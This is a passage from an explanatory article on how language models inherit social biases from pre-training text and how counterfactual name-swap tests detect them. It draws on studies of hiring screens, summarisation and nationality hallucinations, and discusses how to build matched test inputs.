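# Biases that language models inherit from pre-training text, and how to detect them by changing names and other details in the input

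## What an inherited bias is and what a changed input can reveal

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which links some groups of people with particular jobs, places and character traits more often than others. The model learns those links along with grammar and facts. An inherited bias is a skew that one of these links causes in the model's output on a later task, such as screening job applications.

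Nearly every Fortune 500 company uses Workday's AI tools to screen job applicants. In June 2026, a federal judge in California allowed a class action over these tools to proceed. The plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan describe the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), where they test models by giving them two copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's name. Interpreting the results correctly requires some knowledge of how a model comes to associate anything with a name.

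### How a model acquires its associations

A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous collection of text, called the pre-training corpus. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make the tokens that actually occurred more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model pre-trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Some older models, such as RoBERTa, learned to fill in blanked-out words instead. Pre-training produces a base model, which does not follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as one more passage to complete.

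Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on examples of one task, such as biographies labeled with the correct occupation. This changes the model's weights, so the examples can add new associations or weaken existing ones.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user describes the task in the input, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model continues from there. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that instruction tuning, unlike learning from examples in the prompt, changes the weights.

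Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with demonstrations of good answers to instructions. In the preference training that follows, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts fine-tuning as part of post-training, but separating the two helps in tracing a bias, because different people choose the data for each. "Adaptation" covers fine-tuning, prompting and post-training. These stages can overlap with earlier training. The K2 Team, for example, put instruction-following data into a middle stage, while the model was still learning to predict the next token.

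Language models learn stereotypes by learning to predict the next word. For example, "The surgeon picked up" could be followed by "his" or "her". If "his" follows more often in the corpus, giving it the higher probability reduces the model's prediction error, so training adjusts the weights to do this. Training does not distinguish the rules of English from the habits of people who write it, because both help predict the next word.

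Regularities of this sort explain much of how a model handles single words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 versions of models saved at different points in pre-training. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how frequent a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the context. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which placing the word "airplane" before the sentence "I want to become a ..." raised the probability of "pilot". A person's name in a prompt can affect probabilities in the same way. The 98% figure is a maximum for single words in ordinary sentences, so it does not apply directly to an assistant that evaluates a whole job application.

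For stereotypes in particular, the most direct evidence comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They used sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and recorded which version a model found more probable. They then measured how strongly the two key words attract each other in the pre-training text, with a standard quantity called pointwise mutual information:

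PMI(u, v) = log [ p(u, v) / ( p(u) · p(v) ) ]

Here p(u, v) is the probability that the words u and v occur together, and p(u) and p(v) are their separate probabilities. The value is zero if the words are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts. At the start of training, the models' preferences were unrelated to these values, but from step 2,000 onward the correlation was consistently significant. In a one-billion-parameter model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, when general language ability was also improving fast. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that the model learns stereotypes from the same signal that teaches it language. The timing is consistent with this, but their evidence is correlational.

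### Upstream and downstream bias

An upstream bias is a skewed association that a tester can measure in the model itself, apart from any task, such as a preference for "lazy" after "Italy". A downstream bias is a difference between groups in the adapted model's behavior on a task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues measured one bias of each kind for the same occupations.

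Upstream, they asked how strongly RoBERTa ties an occupation to a pronoun in sentences like "she is a nurse". Their score compares the probability p of each pronoun's sentence with a baseline p₀, for which they blank out the occupation:

upstream bias = log [ p(she) / p₀(she) ] − log [ p(he) / p₀(he) ]

A positive score means that the occupation leans towards "she", as "nurse" does. For the downstream test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to name a person's occupation from an online biography and counted how often it was right. Surgeons whose biographies originally used "he" were 1.3 times more likely to get the correct label than surgeons whose biographies used "she". The researchers used a version of the biographies without those pronouns, so the classifier had to rely on other words that go with gender, such as "mother".

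Many papers call upstream bias "intrinsic" and downstream bias "extrinsic". *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) warns against confusing these terms with "implicit" and "explicit", which describe how openly a bias shows, not where it resides.

Bias transfer is the carrying over of upstream bias into downstream bias, and Steed and colleagues gave the idea that it happens a name, the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, the pre-trained model mostly determines the harm downstream. A company that buys a biased model would then have little hope of repairing it with better fine-tuning data, and the duty to act would fall on whoever did the pre-training. The weak form holds only that some of the upstream bias carries over, which leaves room for every later stage to add to it, mask it or reverse it. (Anyone who goes to the original paper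 should know that it calls the "mostly determined" claim the weaker version. The labels here follow how much each claim asserts.)

Finding the same bias in both places does not establish either form. Encyclopedias and online biographies both describe more male surgeons than female ones, so a model could learn the association again from its fine-tuning data, with nothing carried over from pre-training. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extends the hypothesis to prompted models and states explicitly that its evidence for transfer is correlational and that it makes no causal claim. Experiments on transfer have given different results for fine-tuned and prompted models.

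### What a counterfactual pair shows

Most tests for downstream bias rest on a simple comparison. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, looked at a classifier that flags abusive comments. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The second sentence is a perturbed input, a copy of the first with one identity cue changed and the rest kept, and the two together make a counterfactual pair. Garg and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually fair if, for every input x and every perturbed copy x′,

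|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference that the tester will tolerate.

Both inputs in a pair go through the same weights and differ only in the cue. If the outputs differ, the cue caused the difference, which means that the model used the name when the cue is a name.

Economists first used this method on people. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The method suits models better than employers because a model can process each version of a résumé in a fresh session, whereas a recruiter cannot forget the first version before reading the second.

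The inference requires a model that gives the same answer when it gets the same input twice, but many models choose their words partly at random. Gao and colleagues switched the randomness off. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, repeated some of their prompts unchanged to see how much the answers vary by chance.

The comparison also needs two inputs that differ only in the detail being tested, which is hard to achieve. Keita and colleagues turned each of 2,484 résumés into twelve versions that varied the name and title, the pronouns, a line on affiliations and some descriptive wording. All five models they tested gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic", so the gap could not be attributed to gender alone. In a follow-up,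 the researchers separated the cues. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and phrases accounted for the rest.

People tend to conclude too much from a name swap, even when nothing else in the input changes. Names also signal education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues point out, and some carry the reputation of one famous bearer. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) found that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. Their explanation is that a name that often appears in negative passages can take on negative associations. A difference between two names therefore shows only that the model responded to those names. To conclude that it responds to a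 group, a tester needs to find the same pattern across many names.

Researchers often call such tests "probing", by which they mean changing the input and observing the output. In work on the internals of models, the word usually means training a small classifier on the model's activations, the values that pass between its layers, to find out what information they hold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, use it in a related sense, for comparing the activity of individual neurons under two conditions. Testing a model with a counterfactual pair requires no access to its internals, so outsiders can test a commercial model this way.

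### What it leaves open

Comparing paired inputs does not show where a bias came from. Gao and colleagues gave the same 24,024 pairs of applications to fourteen models and asked for a yes or no on each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. Only these pairs, called discordant, carry information about a gap. The applicant with the White-sounding name received the yes in 953 of them and the other applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points over all pairs. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black-sounding names.

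The name swaps can't show whether the first result came from pre-training text and the reversal from post-training, because they would have looked the same if the cause had been different. Gao and colleagues favour this explanation and describe their results as consistent with it. It may well be right, since the first result resembles what field experiments find among human employers, but they compared finished models with one another and did not include the base models behind them.

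A bias could come from several sources. Pre-training text may tie certain names to certain kinds of work. Fine-tuning data can also be skewed, as the biographies are. Post-training passes on the judgements of the people who write and rank the answers, and *Large Language Models* lists the narrow make-up of this group among the method's known weaknesses. The prompt is another source. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, reports that the effects of the test's format are about as large as those of the demographic cues. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which traces reasoning errors rather than social stereotypes, adds chance, because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

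### Harmful and legitimate differences

Some changes to the input should change the output. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clothing store that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and asks which headpiece the store may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The store may apply its rule to a baseball cap, but US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so a model that gives the same answer for a hijab has made a mistake. If only the applicant's first name changes, from Emily to Lakisha, a different answer has no such justification.

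Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups identically. Garg and colleagues had already encountered a problem with that assumption in the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", since only the first is a common insult. They dealt with it by concentrating on comments that human raters had judged harmless, where changing the identity term should rarely matter. Whatever the task, the tester has to decide which pairs should receive equal outputs before running the model, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason for any difference.

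### The order of work

That decision is part of the first step, building the inputs, which also includes choosing the cues and checking that nothing else varies between the two copies. The second step is scoring, which tests whether the differences exceed what chance would produce. If they do, the next step is to look for their source, because the remedy depends on it. Rewriting a prompt takes an afternoon, while changing the pre-training corpus means building the model again.

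The last step is to rerun the test on the task itself. A lower score on a measure of upstream bias is a poor substitute, because that score can change while the model's downstream behaviour stays the same, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

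## A complete example: swapping names in biographies to be summarised

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) carried out most of these steps in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They examined whether summarisation models get a person's nationality wrong because of the person's name. The two models they tested, BART and PEGASUS, both date from 2019 and are far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are out of date. The design is still useful because every input has a known right answer, and because the researchers measured the association in the pre-trained models as well as the errors in the summaries.

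One of their examples is an article about Jung Lee, a well-known French writer from Paris. In BART's summary, Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers. Researchers use the word hallucination for anything in a summary that the source does not support, and Ladhak and colleagues call this type a name-nationality hallucination.

### The biographies and the swap

The dataset, Wiki-Nationality, comes from Wikipedia's list of people by nationality. The researchers kept the opening paragraph of each person's biography and dropped anyone whose page did not state a nationality. That left more than 9,000 people from fifteen nationalities, including 994 Americans and 244 Nigerians.

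The researchers perturbed each biography by replacing every mention of its subject with the name of someone from another country and leaving the rest unchanged. One paragraph describes Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. When the name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara, BART's summary gave Tokyo as his birthplace and added "a Japanese father and French mother", although the paragraph mentions neither Tokyo nor any parents.

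Because the paragraph states the nationality, the tester can mark each summary as right or wrong. The score is

hallucination rate = 100 × (summaries that give the inserted name's nationality instead of the stated one) / (all summaries of perturbed biographies)

Ladhak and colleagues sampled 400 perturbed biographies for each pair of countries.

### How often the name won

They used versions of BART and PEGASUS that other developers had fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. With BART, the hallucination rate was 27.10% for Asian names, 13.08% for European names, 3.66% for African names and 2.83% for names from the Americas (the United States, Cuba and Brazil). The rates with PEGASUS were much lower, at 4.57%, 1.37%, 1.60% and 0.62% in the same order, but Asian names again had the highest rate.

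These averages combine rates that vary widely with the surrounding text. Japanese names in French biographies, the combination in the Tsukahara example, produced the error in 42% of BART's summaries. French names produced it in 51% of summaries when placed in Japanese biographies, but in only about 6% when placed in British ones. Across all the European names, the rate was 21% in Asian and African biographies and 6% in American and European ones. Testing only on American and European biographies would have shown a far wider gap between Asian and European names than these averages do.

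A low rate is also harder to interpret than a high one, because the score counts only one type of mistake. If BART had described a person with a Tanzanian name in a French biography as Kenyan, the score would not have counted the error. The rate for Tanzanian names was zero in every setting, which could mean that BART ignored the names or that it linked them to the wrong country. Models that guess nationality from a name alone often choose the wrong country in the right region. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), when a large language model got the country wrong, it still chose the right region in 86.2% of cases.

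### Recognising a name or remembering a person

Tsukahara is a real person with a Wikipedia page, and pre-training corpora usually include Wikipedia. BART might therefore have memorised facts about him, in which case the error would be weak evidence about Japanese names in general. Ladhak and colleagues argued that, because all their names came from Wikipedia, memorisation should have produced high rates for every country. When they repeated the test with names from another source, the rates were 4% for German names, 2% for French, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese. They concluded that memorisation was not the cause.

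Their published heatmaps support a weaker conclusion. The cells for the Wikipedia names average about 18% for French names and 12% for German ones, so both rates fell sharply once the names no longer came from Wikipedia. The rate for Japanese names fell from about 33% to 19%. We would expect such drops if BART had memorised information about some of the people. But the rate for Chinese names rose from about 16% to 26%. Every Vietnamese figure is the same in both heatmaps, so the Vietnamese names do not add a separate test. Memorisation probably contributed to some of the errors, but it does not explain why Chinese and Japanese names still had much higher rates than German and French ones.

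The two explanations may not be fully separable, because a name from outside Wikipedia can still remind a model of someone who is in it. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model guesses a person's nationality by recalling famous people with the same name. This reduces errors that place a person in the wrong region, but the remaining errors often match the famous namesake's nationality, as when the model labels an Algerian as French.

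### Measuring the association upstream

To measure the upstream bias, Ladhak and colleagues tested BART and PEGASUS before fine-tuning. They gave each model the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of [blank]" and compared the scores it assigned to every possible country. They counted an answer as correct if the person's country scored highest. Two other wordings, such as "[Name] is from [blank]", gave similar results.

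BART was correct for 71.20% of Asian names, 54.50% of European names, 35.33% of African names and 14.33% of names from the Americas. PEGASUS had lower accuracy in every region but was also best on Asian names, at 44.00%. Knowing that Tsukahara is a Japanese name helps a model with some questions, but this knowledge becomes a problem when it overrides contrary information in the text.

The researchers then ranked the fifteen countries by accuracy on this probe and by hallucination rate, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

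ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [ n (n² − 1) ]

Here dᵢ is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. The value is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.81 for PEGASUS. For BART, the paper's text gives 0.83 and its figure gives 0.80. These estimates are rough because there are only fifteen countries. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9.

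The correlation is strong evidence that the errors follow associations that existed before fine-tuning. But part of it may arise because some names are easier to tie to one country than others, a possibility Ladhak and colleagues raise themselves. Many American names could equally be British, so a model will often fail the probe on them and will seldom write "American" after seeing one in a French biography. The Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese languages are each strongly associated with a single country, while Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Some names may also have spellings that are easier to recognise, or the corpus may describe Asian people in a stereotyped way. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

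### Copying, rewording and the choice of fine-tuning

PEGASUS made fewer errors largely because it copied more. The stretches of text it reproduced from the article averaged about 8.5 tokens, compared with about 2 for BART. A model that copies "is a former athlete from France" reproduces the correct country, but when a model composes its own sentence, both the article and the associations in its weights influence which country it names.

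PEGASUS also had weaker associations, which could explain the difference even if copying played no part. But the results for Chinese names suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. On the probe, PEGASUS matched Chinese names to China 87% of the time and BART only 76%, yet PEGASUS's hallucination rate for Asian names overall was about a sixth of BART's. A model can have a strong association that rarely shows in its summaries, so a test on summaries that mostly copy the source can miss a bias that appears in freer ones.

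The hallucination rates also depended on the fine-tuning data. XSum is a noisy dataset, and models trained on it hallucinate a lot. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or from The New York Times, it copied more and the rates fell to single digits. The same countries still had the most hallucinations, and the rank correlation with the upstream probe rose to 0.91 and 0.94.

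They also tried training fewer weights on XSum. One method adds small layers called adapters and trains only those. Another trains only the last layer of the part of the model that writes the summary. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| What was trained in BART | Average copied length (tokens) | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.05 | 2.83 | 13.08 | 27.10 | 3.66 | 12.87 |
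| Adapters only | 1.72 | 2.06 | 8.14 | 12.76 | 1.37 | 6.71 |
| Last layer only | 4.67 | 0.71 | 3.04 | 11.58 | 1.03 | 4.55 |

Training only the last layer made BART copy more, and its summaries matched the reference summaries less well. The adapter version, however, halved the overall rate while copying slightly less than the original, so something besides copying must also keep the bias out of a summary.

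The Asian rate was 2.1 times the European rate with full fine-tuning, 1.6 times with adapters and 3.8 times with last-layer training. Ladhak and colleagues report that the distribution of errors across countries stayed the same, but while the order of the two worst-affected regions did, the proportions changed. Someone who chose by the overall rate alone would pick the last-layer version without noticing that it had the widest relative gap.

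Adapters do not help every model. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, compared similar methods on summaries of political tweets. They measured how far the balance of left-wing and right-wing opinion in a summary departs from the balance in the tweets, on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean too much left-wing opinion. For the smaller of two BART models, given equal numbers of tweets from each side, the score was −0.03 before fine-tuning, −0.26 after full fine-tuning and −0.05 with adapters. For the smallest version of T5, another 2019 model, the score was worse with adapters (−0.35) than with full fine-tuning (−0.19). The advantage of training fewer weights also shrank when the fine-tuning tweets covered only one topic. In this task, much of the bias appeared during fine-tuning, so a model with little bias beforehand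 could still produce unfair summaries.

### What the study leaves open

Ladhak and colleagues showed that the associations existed before fine-tuning and that the errors reflected them. Because they never edited a pre-training corpus, they could not say which text had produced the associations, and they left that question to experiments that do. Comparing BART with PEGASUS does not answer it either, because the two models differ in their training tasks as well as their corpora. BART learned to restore documents with missing passages and shuffled sentences, while PEGASUS learned to regenerate whole sentences that its developers had removed.

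Conflicts between a name and the text around it also affect newer models. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, wrote prompts that pair common names with countries where they are not typical, and asked which person came from where. They tested fourteen models, including Llama-3-70B, and describe a regional bias in how the models matched names with countries. In a related task, they gave the models false statements about famous people's countries. Models that knew more facts often had more trouble keeping to the text they were given, which suggests that greater knowledge alone will not solve the problem.

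Results differ when the model has no source text. *NameBERT* (2026) examines the wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to factual questions whose answer is a person's name. The mix of nationalities among the wrong names was close to the mix among the right ones. This is evidence against one possible bias, the replacement of, say, Japanese names with English ones, but the questions came with no document that could contradict the model. *AdvSumm* (2025) also uses the original name swap, to check a training method meant to reduce bias.

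### Separating the summariser's bias from the article's

With Wiki-Nationality, it is easy to tell whether the model or the source text is responsible for a bias, because the biography states the correct answer. This is harder with ordinary news, where a summary may mention more men than women because the article does.

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) shows that bias scores computed on ordinary news articles can be badly misleading. In two standard news datasets, 62% and 74% of the gendered words counted were male. Steen and Markert wrote one program that picks three sentences at random, so it cannot favour anyone, and a sexist one that prefers male words in sports articles and female words in family articles. A common test, which counts any departure from equal numbers of male and female words as bias, gave the random program a bias score of 0.15 on one dataset and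 the sexist program only 0.02. Correcting for the number of male and female words in the articles helped, but a program that only wrote longer summaries of sports articles still scored as more biased than the sexist one.

They concluded that the articles themselves had to be balanced. They swapped first names, pronouns and titles in 683 newswire articles to make twenty versions of each, with men and women in comparable roles. They gave these to seven summarisers, including BART, PEGASUS and three sizes of Llama 2. Gender had almost no effect on who appeared in the summary, as the odds of a mention differed by at most 4%. To check that their test could find a bias, they told one Llama 2 model to focus on the women, and the difference rose to 71%.

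The summarisers did show bias in the people they invented, as they did with invented nationalities. BART fine-tuned on XSum added 1,465 mentions of men who were not in the article and 212 of women. Some of these were original names that the model restored, such as George W. Bush, which partly reflects who was in the news when the articles appeared. It also wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, usually about an appointment to a powerful position, and "first man" once.

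Other models show bias in what they leave out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 records about older people in London, made a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarise them. Google's Gemma mentioned physical and mental health more often for men. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "health complications". Both summaries are true to the record, so measuring the hallucination rate would not have revealed the difference. Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found 18 in about 1.6 million checks. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, but Rickman had also used it to write the swapped records, so they may have suited it unusually well.

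Results for job applications are more mixed. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) swapped names on résumés and compared six models' summaries on measures such as reading ease and how positive the language was. Up to 20% of their statistical tests found a difference by race, and up to 3% found one by gender. These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how many summaries were biased. One of the models, Command-R, showed no difference by race.

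A swap is not always possible. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories. Changing a speaker's race would have meant rewriting their life story, so the researchers left the interviews unchanged and added a sentence to the prompt stating the speaker's race and gender. Without that sentence, the models found the theme of faith more often in Black people's stories, but Black participants also described themselves as more religious, so the difference may be accurate. A change that appears when the sentence is added must come from the model. With the sentence, all three models named self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. This method tests how a model responds to an explicit label, so it can miss a bias that the interview's wording triggers.

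The effects of other features of the text can look like bias against a group. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that five models gave too little space to people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and that this effect was stronger than the differences between languages. A test that compares speakers from two groups therefore has to keep their positions the same. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries changed the tone of their sources in 21.86% of cases. Only a comparison between groups can show whether such changes affect one group more than another.

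Finally, a model can write fair summaries and still make unfair decisions. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same requests for things like loans and visas with different names, ages and backgrounds. When the models had to answer yes or no, they favoured women, younger people and African Americans. The researchers then had them summarise the requests, masked the demographic words and asked for a decision on each summary. Almost all the differences disappeared. Copying the original wording doesn't explain this well, because GPT-3.5 copied much less of it than GPT-4o, yet its summaries showed only one significant effect, for age, which may have been chance.

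## Building the test inputs: what to change and what to hold fixed

To build new counterfactual pairs, a tester has to choose a cue, find a text to put it in, and change the cue without changing anything else. Each choice affects what a difference in the model's output means.

### Choosing the cue

Identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black" state the group explicitly. But job applications rarely describe people this way, so a model's response to these terms may not reliably predict its response to a real document. Nationality words are also explicit, but they can carry information relevant to the task. For example, a Japanese applicant for a job in Paris may need a work permit, while a Spanish applicant does not.

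English pronouns signal almost nothing but gender, so they are the cleanest cue for it. They can't be used to test for racial bias. Phrases such as "my wife" and "my husband" also signal gender, but swapping them changes what a reader will assume about the speaker too.

Dialect can signal region, class and ethnicity. Changing it alters many words and spellings at once, so it is hard to show that the two versions mean the same thing. The section on prompted assistants covers the results of dialect tests.

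Names appear in almost every document about a person, which makes them the most realistic cue. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a name signals several things at once.

### Choosing the text around it

The simplest carrier text (the passage that surrounds the cue) is a template with a blank for the person. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote eleven such templates, including "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The person blank takes one of forty first names or twenty noun phrases such as "my daughter". Seven of the templates also take one of twenty emotion words, so the full set, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus, has 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

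They ran it on 219 entries to a 2018 competition for systems that score the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. Depending on the emotion, roughly 75% to 86% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. Most gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness. The average differences were at most about 0.03, but one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. Those systems are long out of date, but the corpus is still used frequently, according to the 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*.

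Templates give the tester full control, but the result can depend on how the template is worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and wrote 40 rewordings with much the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". For 13 of the 40, a statistical test for gender bias in a RoBERTa classifier gave a different result from the original template. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because a small shift can make a significant result insignificant, and only one rewording reversed the direction of the bias.

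The blank-filling results are harder to dismiss. With the template "[person] is [trait]", RoBERTa linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. A tester who used only one of these templates could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

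Current models may be less sensitive to wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had two closed models rate 500 places on topics such as residents' intelligence. It reworded the instructions, paraphrased the topics and changed the rating scale, and neither model's bias was weaker under the original wording. One model, GPT-6 Luna, gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality under nearly every version. The correlation disappeared only when the scale was reversed and the places were identified by name. Because of that exception, testing several wordings is still worth the small extra effort.

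Using real documents as test inputs avoids the artificial simplicity of templates. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 short online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each with a name. They searched for pronouns rather than names because comments that already contained certain names might have come disproportionately from certain cultures. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, used a program to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets and replace them with common names from other countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country.

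Real text contains other cues, such as a neighbourhood, a school or a turn of phrase, that may conflict with the new name. The document may also have been in the model's pre-training data, as with the Wikipedia biographies in the previous section.

A language model can rewrite a document for a different identity and correct details that a simple replacement would miss. Barriere and Cifuentes suggest this to make perturbed inputs more natural. But the model may also change the tone, drop a qualification or add a stereotype. The tester therefore has to compare the two versions word by word and reject any pair with an unexplained change. It is also better to test a different model from the one that did the rewriting. The study of care records described earlier used Llama 3 for both.

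Real documents of the kind a system will process are usually the best inputs for a test meant to inform a decision about that system. Templates are more useful for finding out which part of a sentence affects the model's output.

### Making the swap

A long document may give a name in full, then as a surname, a nickname or part of an email address. If the tester misses one of these, the text appears to be about two people. Automatic tools also make mistakes. Barriere and Cifuentes point out that Claude can be a man's or a woman's name, and that their program would treat a man whose surname is Jane as a woman.

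Each sentence has to remain grammatical after the change. Kiritchenko and Mohammad replaced "she" with "her" where the person was the object of the sentence, and "a" with "an" before a vowel. Ordinary text is harder to change correctly, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Replacing every "her" with "his" turns "we hired her" into "we hired his", and the model may then react to the error.

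Some changes make a text false or alter the correct answer. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, give the question "What year was Adam Smith born?", whose answer is 1723. Changing Adam to Bessie changes the answer to 1894. A sentence's meaning can also depend on the name in it. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores.

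Other changes have no single correct form. If a text about a man mentions "his wife", the tester can write a female version in which she has a wife or one in which she has a husband. The first changes only the person's gender but makes her gay, while the second keeps her straight by changing her spouse's gender too. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses the same choice in the case of a man fired for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, but a woman married to a woman would not. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on which comparison is right, and no experiment can settle that. The simplest options are to avoid such details in the carrier text or to run both versions and report their results separately.

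### What a name signals besides the group

Two names can signal race about equally strongly and still suggest very different backgrounds. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) gives an example from New York State birth records. Black mothers gave birth to 91.8% of the children named DaQuan and 92.1% of those named Jabari, but only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

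People also infer class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents associated names typical of Black and Hispanic people with lower education, income and social class. In one survey, respondents were told which degree the person held. They still ranked people with Black names lower, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

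Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, had found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on résumés. The two findings are compatible, since people may form an impression of someone's class without acting on it when they choose whom to interview. Both findings are about people, so neither shows whether a language model infers class from a name or acts on it.

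Names can suggest a person's age too. Nancy was most popular in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, so replacing it with a name that became popular recently makes the person seem younger. What a name suggests also depends on the country. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) that Nicola and Andrea tend to be boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, and that Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class.

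The signals that a name gives about race and education are hard to separate. In a survey of 7,881 people, Gaddis found that names favoured by highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be recognised as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A tester who keeps only the most recognisable names will therefore tend to pick names that also signal less education.

### Token count and frequency

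Names also differ in how many tokens they contain. The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. BERT, a Google model from 2018, treats "Nancy" as one token, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it into "N" and "ancy". White male names are more likely than others to be a single token, because they occur more often in pre-training text. If a model responds differently to White and Black names, part of the difference could therefore come from how the names are split.

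An and Rudinger designed an experiment to separate the effect of a name's demographic associations from the effect of its token count. They sorted names into 24 subgroups by race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), gender, and whether BERT's tokeniser produced one, two or three tokens. Each subgroup had 30 names, except that they found only 7 Asian male and 19 Asian female names with three tokens. The full set contained 686 names.

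They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on what anyone is called. A program generated a very large number of wrong answers, and the researchers recorded which ones misled a BERT model fine-tuned on such questions. For each name n and word w they calculated

success rate(w, n) = (wrong answers containing w that the model chose when the text named n) / (all wrong answers containing w offered with n)

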